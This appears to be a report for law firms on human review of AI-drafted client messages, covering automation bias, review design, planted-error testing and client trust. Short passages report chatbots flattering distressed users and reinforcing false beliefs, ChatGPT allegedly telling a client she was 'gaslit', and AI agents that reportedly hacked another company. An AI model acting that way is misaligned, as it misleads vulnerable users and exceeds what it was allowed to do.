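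Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. If 13 to 15 is the range across the four errors, as it appears to be, only 25% to 35% of the doctors caught any given error. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

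The two sets of figures also suggest that in roughly three in ten reviews, the doctor changed the draft but left the error in place. A law firm that counts every edited draft as properly reviewed would overlook this kind of failure. The lawyer might soften the greeting in the bicycle letter, add a line about the invoice and still send the wrong inspection date.

The simulation was small and the patients were fictitious, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real clinic, let alone a law firm. Clinicians working with real patients seem warier of AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three trials on live hospital systems, staff used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. These figures are some evidence against the fear that busy professionals will send whatever the software offers.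 They don't measure how many errors remained in the drafts staff used, and some of those errors could be grave. In another of the studies, about 7% of drafts on cancer care posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that a reviewer can check such a note against what the speaker said. Replies to patients' questions and most legal advice have no single original to check against. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

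### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A lawyer makes an error of commission if she approves the inspection date in a draft when the engineer's email in the file contradicts it. If she forgets to tell the cyclist to photograph the damage because the draft doesn't mention photographs, that is an error of omission.

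*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong, so a firm can't solve the problem simply by having a partner review the drafts.

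How hard a draft is to check also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to the software more when its output was harder to verify. Firms can act on this, because they can make a hearing date much easier to check than a radiologist can make a mammogram.

Fluent writing probably makes automation bias worse. Readers often take clumsy sentences as a sign of carelessness, but a language model's errors appear in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not directly tested.

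A low error rate can have a similar effect, though this too is reasoning rather than an experimental finding. If a lawyer reviews 25 drafts a day and 4% contain errors, she should find about one a day, often enough to remember why she is checking. If the system improves and only 0.4% contain errors, she should find about one every ten working days. By then she has approved more than two hundred sound drafts and learned from them that reading closely is a waste of time, so she may well miss the next error.

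### The evidence on lawyers

No published study seems to have tested practising lawyers by having them review AI drafts that contain planted errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly require careful human review without evidence of how well it works. Existing studies measure how often particular legal AI tools fail, but not how likely a person is to notice the errors.

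The closest evidence comes from experiments with law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 students wrote a legal analysis without AI and then used AI to revise it. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Even after working through the problem themselves, some students accepted changes they should have rejected. The precaution suggested earlier for legal advice, writing down one's own view before opening an AI draft, is therefore sensible but not sufficient.

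A firm can have both training and a review process and still miss AI errors. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for inaccurate AI-generated citations in a motion (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). Before they can use generative AI, its lawyers must complete two training modules, where they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything" (Law360, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*). The firm admitted in a letter that people working on the motion had not followed its AI policy (quoted in Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). A separate review of the citations also missed the errors.

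One failure doesn't prove the training was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it prevented. But opposing lawyers found these errors, and they don't see the firm's messages to its clients. If the firm's reviewer misses the wrong inspection date, the cyclist will be the next person to read it.

### Caddy, an assistant with a supervisor's approval

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, gives free advice on problems such as debt, benefits and housing. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard, and supervisors couldn't keep up. The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford worked with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence to develop Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts answers for supervisors to check.

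An adviser types a question from a client's case into Caddy, which searches a limited set of trusted sources (two websites in the pilot) and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor can edit the draft and then has to press thumbs up or thumbs down. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the project's documentation, advisers see only the answers that a supervisor has approved; if the supervisor refuses one, they see the supervisor's comments instead. Caddy never communicates with the client, so the adviser explains the approved answer in person, by phone or in writing.

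The developers tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. *Caddy*, the government's short summary of the initial results, reports that 80% of the answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Generating, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* gives the earlier response time as ten minutes, which makes the reduction 60%, although the article says 50%. The results cover more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, and advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice.

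Stanford Law School's article treats the 80% approval rate as the share of correct answers, which would be right only if the supervisors made no mistakes. The same rate could come from a tool that is right 80% of the time with perfect supervisors, or from one that is right 70% of the time with supervisors who miss a third of its wrong answers. Readers can't distinguish between these cases because the published results don't include the share of wrong answers that supervisors caught. The advisers' confidence doesn't help either, since automation bias would raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

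Caddy's design is still a good model for a law firm. A supervisor must approve or reject each draft before it goes any further, rejecting it is as easy as approving it, and an adviser who knows the client reads the answer before passing it on. The adviser might notice, for example, that a correct answer about housing benefit doesn't fit a client who moved out last week.

But some advisers in the pilot asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, because waiting for a supervisor caused delays. *Building better frontline services*, a later government page, reports that more than 40 local offices use Caddy and that it sends answers for human checks "when needed", but doesn't explain who decides when a check is needed. It also gives a 90% approval rating, which reflects the advisers' opinion of the tool, not the share of answers that supervisors approved.

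### Building a review that is more than a click

The lawyer reviewing the bicycle letter should see the cyclist's question, the draft and the documents it relies on together on one screen. If she has to open another program and search for an email to check a sentence, she will check fewer sentences. The screen should show the original documents rather than the AI system's explanation of its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. The screen should also list newer documents on the same subject, because if it shows only the passage the model used, the lawyer will see the letter arranging the inspection for 14 May and miss the email postponing it.

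Experiments on highlighting suggest that such a screen can save time. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. AI highlighting made the students about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. In an earlier study described in the same paper, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not save time. The first kind of highlighting also increased the reviewers' trust in the summaries, which is useful only if the summaries are reliable. These results concern speed and general quality, so a firm would still have to test whether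 its own screen helps reviewers catch more of the errors in drafts.

Software can also mark every date, sum of money, name and statement of law in the draft so that the lawyer confirms each one against its source. Marking all of them is safer than marking only those that look suspicious, because reviewers may assume anything unmarked is correct. If the firm records dates and amounts in fields that have been checked, ordinary software can compare them with the draft and block the draft if they don't match.

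Automatic checking of legal claims is harder. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether five AI models could detect citation errors inserted into excerpts from court briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who sees several false alarms may start to dismiss real errors too. Newer models may do better, but all five struggled with subtler errors.

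Marking can't help with facts that the draft leaves out. Williams points out that a reviewer can check a citation against a database, but can find an omission only by redoing the work. For common questions, a lawyer can do much of that work once and turn it into a short checklist. For damaged property in an injury case, the list might ask whether the insurer has inspected it, whether the client has photographed it and whether she is keeping the broken parts. The reviewer should read the question and the checklist before the draft, so that she already knows what the answer needs. This order is supported by reasoning, and the Minnesota trial shows that people can form a sound view and then abandon it.

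A draft should be sent only when a lawyer decides to send it, never because a timer has expired, and the system should not offer an "approve all" button for individual advice. The weekly list of hearing reminders can be an exception if each date appears beside the court's notice, because the lawyer only has to compare the two columns. Ticking a row of boxes can become as automatic as pressing a single button, so it is better to ask for one thing that the lawyer can't supply without looking, such as typing the date of the inspection from the engineer's report. In the bicycle case, she would discover that there is no report. Rejecting a draft should also be easy. If it means writing a new letter from scratch, a tired lawyer has a reason to decide that the draft is good enough.

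The system should save the original draft, the version sent, the reviewer's name, the time spent and the reason for each substantial change. In one of the hospital trials in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors tended to keep a draft's pleasantries and change its substance. Other reviewers may do the opposite, so a firm should count corrected facts separately from changes of tone. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Time records can help distinguish the two, since a lawyer who approves a three-paragraph letter after five seconds hasn't checked it.

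Limiting how many drafts one person may approve in an hour helps give reviewers time to check each one. At two minutes each, a reviewer with no breaks or interruptions could approve 30. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, or about 13 an hour. Legal messages have no established limit, and the right number depends on their length and difficulty. A firm might start with 15 an hour and adjust it if tests show that reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session.

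Limiting reviewers' workload creates queues, and clients already complain about delay. A firm can shorten the queues by adding reviewers or sending them fewer drafts. Citizens Advice planned a bank of vetted answers that staff could reuse without a fresh review, and a law firm can similarly reduce the number of drafts needing review by pre-approving answers to general questions.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

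A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting errors in some drafts. Staff take a sound draft, change the hearing date or remove a warning about a deadline, and place it in the normal queue. If the reviewer corrects the error, the firm records a catch. If she approves the draft, the system blocks the message, shows her what she missed and returns the correct version. The block has to be reliable, because otherwise the firm could send a client an error it planted. Using invented clients is safer still, provided reviewers can't easily recognise them.

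Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since they would no longer go weeks without finding an error. The evidence is indirect. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how much they verify AI output. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored an average of 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Perhaps the experience made them more careful, but careful students are also more likely to discover fabrications. The scores are also self-reported and may not match what the students actually do.

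The firm should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, or the first one will feel like a trap. It should plant the kinds of error that its system makes, including omissions and unfounded optimism, because a test made up of obvious mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Planting too many errors would also overstate it. In the doctors' simulation, 22% of the drafts were wrong, and someone who expects an error in every fifth draft reads more carefully than someone who expects one in every hundred.

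A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A small firm may need a year to plant that many errors, so it should pool results for all its reviewers before drawing conclusions about any one of them. Planted errors test the reviewers, not the AI system, so the firm also needs to sample sent messages to learn how often real errors get through.

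### What review costs and what it prevents

Once a firm has estimates of its error rate and catch rate, it can calculate how many errors reach clients:

Errors sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

At a hypothetical firm, AI writes 500 drafts a month, and 4% contain an error. A reviewer who catches 60% of these 20 errors corrects 12 and sends 8. If her time is worth $240 an hour and she spends two minutes on each draft, review costs $8 a draft, or $4,000 a month. That is about $333 for each error caught, so review pays for itself if the average error caught would have cost more than that.

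The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors sent | Review cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 14 | $667 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | $333 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | $222 |

The first row is close to the rate that the doctors' simulation implies. At that rate, a firm pays the full $4,000 and 14 of the 20 errors still reach clients, who may trust the messages more because a lawyer approved them.

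A firm choosing between a quick review and a thorough one should compare the total cost of review and errors, because the cost per error caught can be misleading. Suppose a 15-second glance costs $1 a draft and catches 10% of errors. It catches 2 errors for $500, or $250 each, which is less per error than the two-minute review. But it also misses 18 errors. If the average error costs $1,000, review and errors together cost $18,500 a month with the glance and $12,000 with the two-minute review.

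A more accurate AI may not reduce the number of errors clients receive if reviewers become less careful. At 500 drafts a month, if the error rate falls from 4% to 2% but reviewers' catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, clients still receive 8 errors a month. Review can cost less without being worse. A paralegal whose time is worth $90 an hour can check a date against a court notice in two minutes, at a cost of $3. With a 4% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the check is worth paying for if an average error costs more than $125.

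The $8 isn't all extra spending, because without AI the lawyer would write the message herself. Medical studies suggest the saving on writing may be modest. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds a reply. In a trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, drafts increased doctors' reading time without changing their reply time. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages, which found that drafts often created more editing work than they saved. A firm that expects large savings from reviewed messages may therefore be relying on reviewers to skip the checking.

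An average cost per error is hard to estimate and hides large differences. Nineteen of the 20 errors might cost $50 each, and the other might be a wrong hearing date that causes a tenant to lose her home. The average would then depend almost entirely on the dollar value the firm assigned to the home. It makes more sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of message, and to spend little on reviewing document requests and much more on reviewing messages about deadlines. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of clients. If the system writes worse Spanish than English, most of the errors may affect Spanish-speaking clients, and a low overall error rate would hide this.

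The choice of whose losses to count matters even more. A firm that pays for review but counts only its own losses from errors, such as refunds and malpractice claims, will review too little. The evicted tenant may never sue, and if she does, a court may award her little for having to move her children to a new school mid-year. No later payment would put the mistake right for a client facing deportation. Professional rules don't let a firm skip a required review even if it costs more than it is expected to save, so the calculation is useful mainly for deciding how much time to spend on a review. Even having a second person check the notice of the tenant's hearing would add only a few dollars.

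## How automation affects clients' trust

An automated letter that mistakenly tells a cyclist to repair her damaged bicycle harms her only if she acts on it. If she trusts the letter and has the bent frame repaired, she loses evidence. The same trust protects her when a letter correctly warns her not to speak to the insurer. A firm that automates messages therefore has to ask whether clients still believe what it sends, and also whether they believe it too readily.

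Some researchers report that people prefer advice from AI, while others report that people trust it less. These findings can seem contradictory partly because the researchers use the word "trust" for four different things.

| Meaning of trust | What it would mean for the cyclist |
|---|---|
| Belief in the text | She thinks the letter is accurate and answers her question |
| Belief in the lawyer | She thinks her lawyer is competent, honest and on her side |
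| Willingness to act | She takes the bicycle to the shop |
| Deserved confidence | The letter is right, so she is safe to rely on it |

A client can have one kind of trust without the others. She may like a letter but think less of the lawyer for leaving it to software, or doubt a letter but follow it because she has nobody else to ask. Surveys can measure what clients think of the letter, what they think of the lawyer, and whether they follow the advice, but somebody has to check the advice to find out whether their confidence is deserved.

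### Acting on advice from a lawyer or a language model

Schneiders and colleagues, whose work on advice from an undisclosed source came up earlier, measured how willing people were to act on legal advice. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, based on real posts in a British online forum. Three lawyers answered the questions in their own fields, and ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old, answered the same questions. Participants living in the UK each read nine answers from lawyers and nine from the model, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer.

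| Experiment | Participants | Average for the model's advice | Average for the lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants who didn't know the source preferred the model's advice to the lawyers', by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Among those who knew the source, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Labeling the model's advice as AI didn't lower its score, but the lawyers' advice scored 0.56 points higher when labeled. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and the evidence that the labels changed the preference is weak. The researchers suggest that some participants may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more.

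In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most clients would therefore often misjudge who had drafted a letter.

The preference is hard to interpret because the answers differed in writing style. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on a readability index where 60 already counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Participants may have taken complicated language as a sign of good advice. The format was also unfamiliar to the lawyers, who rarely answer a legal problem in one paragraph, and lawyers tend to hedge where a language model sounds certain.

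The researchers didn't test whether the advice was accurate, and the model's advice sometimes conflicted with the lawyer's. In one question, a homeowner said the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The model advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might pay for a timber fence that the law didn't require.

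Research on medical messages also suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to quality. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* reports that people were consistently more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians'. But they were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, while clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest for information and empathy. A law firm that judges its system by client ratings could keep a version that writes confident, pleasant letters that are wrong.

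### What an AI label does to trust

The largest set of experiments on disclosure concerns belief in the person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. The pair ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples:

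- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed it.

The designers are the closest comparison to lawyers, because their clients also pay for a professional's skill. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. These results suggest that adding "A lawyer has reviewed this" to a message won't fully restore clients' trust. Frequent AI users also lost trust, so a firm can't assume that its more technically minded clients won't mind.

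Staying silent about AI use can damage trust more than disclosing it. Ober reports that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, but the article doesn't say by how much, so a firm can't calculate whether disclosure is better for trust on average. The answer depends on that figure and on the chance of discovery. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, silence does less expected damage only when the chance of discovery is below one half. Discovery is fairly likely over a year-long injury case, because the client receives bills, can request the file and may hear about the software from any of several staff. In some situations, lawyers also have a duty to disclose AI use, regardless of the effect on trust.

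One explanation for the loss of trust is that people see AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* reports experiments in which disclosing AI use made the work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. A client might similarly doubt that lawyers normally work this way, that their own lawyer made an effort, and that the words are the lawyer's own. The first doubt should fade as AI becomes normal in law firms, but the other two may last longer. An article from the University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, leaves open whether the loss of trust will fade.

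Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a written message with different accounts of its authorship. Participants judged it less favourably when told that AI had written it, and even when told that AI had only assisted.

The loss of trust looks much smaller when researchers ask about the message instead of the sender. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They read replies to three invented patients: one wanted a prescription refill, one asked about a side effect, and one had a scan that showed a possible cancer. Doctors had written half of the replies and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had written the rest. To measure the effects of the text and the label separately, the researchers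 labelled each reply as written by a person, as written by AI, or not at all, regardless of who had written it.

On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', and felt 0.43 points more cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label lowered satisfaction by about the same amount whether the AI or a doctor had written the reply, so a correctly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher on satisfaction than a correctly labelled doctor's reply.

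Those AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the doctors', and two doctors had checked them for accuracy, a check that a law firm's automated messages don't get. The participants were also reading about other people's problems. The label did no more harm for the possible cancer than for the refill, but the researchers warned that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. These results are too little evidence to justify automating bad news.

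Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five possible disclosures. The most popular, which a third of them ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." A law firm should copy this wording only if it is true.

Together, these results suggest that a client can like a labelled letter and still think less of the lawyer who sent it. A firm that surveys clients only about its messages could easily miss the damage to the relationship.

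Clients may suspect that AI wrote a letter even when it didn't, so avoiding AI doesn't remove the risk to their trust. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with machine-learning expertise judged summaries of research papers. They couldn't reliably identify the ones AI had written, but they were confident in their guesses, and those guesses affected their ratings. They gave the best ratings to summaries that a person had written and a model had then edited. The texts were scientific and the model was small, so the study is only weak evidence about legal letters, but it favours having the lawyer write the substance of a difficult letter and using AI to improve the prose.

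### Who answers for the advice

Surveys of the general public show cautious acceptance of AI for legal questions. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025. Participants read a story in which a landlord and a tenant each ask an AI system about their rights, then rated their agreement that the benefits of using AI for legal consultation outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. Participants' most common worry was that AI makes mistakes, followed by gaps in the system's data or legal knowledge and then the missing human element. The benefits they mentioned most were help with procedure and saving time and money.

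Some participants would accept AI only if it was supervised. One wrote that "lawyers would also have to be sitting in the background". In the story, people used AI by themselves, so the average doesn't measure how clients would feel about a law firm's own system.

How often clients use AI is a poor guide to what they think of it. In the German survey, people who used generative AI more often were not measurably more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and older people were slightly more likely to think so. Similarly, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) found that Danes were far more likely than Romanians to have used generative AI recently (48.4% against 17.8%), but that Romanians trusted AI slightly more. A firm shouldn't assume that young clients want a chatbot or that older ones don't, but it can ask them.

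People also accept AI less readily in law than in some other settings. Lucau and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 40% of Danes were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and the handling of public cases. Clients who happily use a shop's chatbot may therefore object to the same software on a law firm's website.

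Ploug and colleagues used a conjoint experiment to study what would make people trust AI in different fields. In this type of experiment, participants compare options that differ in several features at once, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Three samples of about 300 Danish adults considered AI in a decision about a home loan, a diagnosis of skin cancer or a finding of guilt in an assault case. Precision mattered most for the diagnosis, while having a professional responsible for the final decision mattered most for the loan and the assault case. In all three fields, the absence of a feature that people wanted reduced trust more than its presence increased it.

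The public may care more about who takes responsibility for a criminal verdict, which could send somebody to prison, than for a letter about a damaged bicycle. If the result does apply to client communications, leaving clients unsure who is responsible would hurt a firm more than advertising its lawyers' supervision would help it. Every automated message could name the lawyer in charge of the case and give a direct way to reach her.

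This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell even when a person had reviewed the AI's work, because they compared disclosed AI use with no disclosure, while the Danish researchers compared different ways of using AI. Both results fit a study of 1,183 people, cited by Schneiders and colleagues, in which participants preferred a human doctor, then a doctor assisted by AI, and then AI alone. A responsible lawyer can make AI more acceptable to clients, but they may still prefer a lawyer who doesn't use it.

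### When AI corrects the expert

Some firms use AI to check a lawyer's work as well as to draft it. If the client sees the correction, the lawyer may lose trust even though the mistake did no harm. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and showed them a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician checked the work against a reference book, asked an AI system for help, or worked while the AI monitored the scan automatically. Some participants saw the technician make and correct two errors, and others saw none. Every video ended with a successful scan.

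The researchers combined their results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advising, for a total of 323 people. The experts' errors lowered all eight of their ratings, including those for integrity and goodwill as well as skill. Trust in the AI didn't change significantly, which is unsurprising because the AI in these experiments never made a mistake.

This is a reason for law firms not to show clients internal corrections. A portal message such as "AI corrected the hearing date in your lawyer's draft" would give the tenant no information she needs and might make her doubt a lawyer whose process worked. But she does need to know about an error that has already reached her, because she may have acted on it.

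How the expert used AI mattered in the medical experiment but not in the advising one. Patients rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored every scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI or had to ask for its help. Patients may have seen routine checking as a sign of high standards and asking for help as a sign of uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test the reason. Kim and colleagues had no legal data, and since their results differed between the two fields, the medical result may not hold in law.

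### Clients who check their lawyer with a chatbot

A firm can't stop clients from pasting its letters into a chatbot, even though it can control its own use of AI. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

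Only 6% of these people had relied on AI alone. Chatbot users had consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9%, compared with 44.6% of everyone else). Chatbots may be replacing some solicitors, or people who can't afford a solicitor may be turning to chatbots. The figures imply that about one in eight of the roughly 610 people who sought a solicitor's advice had also asked a chatbot about the dispute.

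Some clients use chatbots to understand or check their lawyers' work. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) describes conversations shared by 77 people. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Others asked whether their solicitor had behaved properly. One thought it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height, and another asked whether it was appropriate for a conveyancer to request mortgage funds without the client's consent. People chose which conversations to share, so these examples can't show how common such checks are.

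A firm can easily act on the request for plain language. If clients need a chatbot to understand a letter, the firm could use a language model to simplify it before sending and have the lawyer confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. Clients would then have less reason to put confidential letters into a public chatbot.

A client who asks a chatbot to check the lawyer's conduct may have lost some trust, or may just be careful. A second opinion can catch a real mistake, and a reassuring answer may increase the client's trust in the lawyer. But the chatbot has only the information the client gives it. If the cyclist asked one about the letter telling her to repair her bicycle, it couldn't find the wrong inspection date, because the engineer's email is in the firm's file. It might instead criticize something harmless. A chatbot asked about the use of Google Maps might do the same if it had no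 information about why the building's height mattered or how precise the figure had to be.

The chatbot may also agree too readily. Many people in the survey wanted reassurance as well as information, and some said they felt frightened or powerless. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers. If a distressed client asks whether her lawyer has let her down, the chatbot may therefore sympathize and say yes on weak grounds.

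Lawyers can make it easier for clients to raise these doubts, for example by writing in the first letter, "If you read or hear something that doesn't match my advice, please send it to me and I'll explain." The lawyer should then address the client's specific point, because saying only that chatbots are unreliable would give the client another reason for doubt.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The lawsuit against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court, discussed earlier under unauthorised practice, describes an extreme case of a client trusting a chatbot over her lawyer. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her that the release she had signed prevented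 it. She then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether she had been "gaslit", and fired her lawyers after it answered yes.

Nippon Life says that she then brought two lawsuits with ChatGPT's help and made more than 60 filings across them. The filings allegedly included an invented citation and unfounded accusations against one of the insurer's lawyers.

These are one side's allegations. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) claims direct knowledge only of its own actions. It makes its other allegations, including those about Dela Torre's exchanges with her lawyer and ChatGPT, "upon information and belief". The insurer also has an interest in showing that her settlement was final and that ChatGPT persuaded her to challenge it.

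If the account is accurate, all four meanings of trust played a part. Dela Torre believed ChatGPT's text, lost belief in her lawyer and acted on the result, but her confidence in it was probably undeserved, because a signed release usually does end a claim. She was also asking about her lawyer's honesty, which ChatGPT couldn't assess from only one side of the dispute. Her lawyer had given her a candid answer that she didn't want. Lawyers can't avoid giving such answers, but a conversation about why the release was final and what she had received for it might have made her less likely to seek a second opinion from software.

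In this case, Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, not Dela Torre. Besides unlicensed practice, the insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the legal process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May to end the case, arguing that any complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT.

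OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but also argues that software that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent required for the claims of interference and abuse of process. These positions are compatible, since a calculator can help with a tax return without intending anything, although Kalish thinks they conflict. Nippon Life's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. Nippon Life also points out that when OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents hacked another company, it described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

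The licensing claim faces a different obstacle because Nippon Life relied on a law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a later Illinois law, from 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. As of 9 October 2026, the court had not decided whether to dismiss the case.

Clients may ask a law firm's chatbot whether their lawyer is doing a good job. If the chatbot agrees with every complaint, it may turn a client against the firm, and if it always defends the lawyer, it may falsely reassure a client whose lawyer has made a mistake. The firm should have the chatbot pass such questions to a person, preferably someone other than the lawyer in question.

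### Retention, complaints and candour

None of the experiments and surveys described above followed a law firm's clients before and after the firm automated its messages. They measured ratings, choices between invented cases, or what people remembered doing. A firm can't learn from them whether its own clients will stay, complain or hold back information, and these behaviors may not change in the same direction as ratings.

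Clients often stay with a lawyer after losing some trust in them. A client who dislikes automated updates may stay because changing firms halfway through a case means finding another lawyer, repeating her story and perhaps arguing over fees. A firm that loses no clients could therefore conclude too quickly that they are content. The number of complaints is also hard to interpret, because automatic updates may prevent complaints about silence but cause new ones about impersonal replies, so the total could stay the same.

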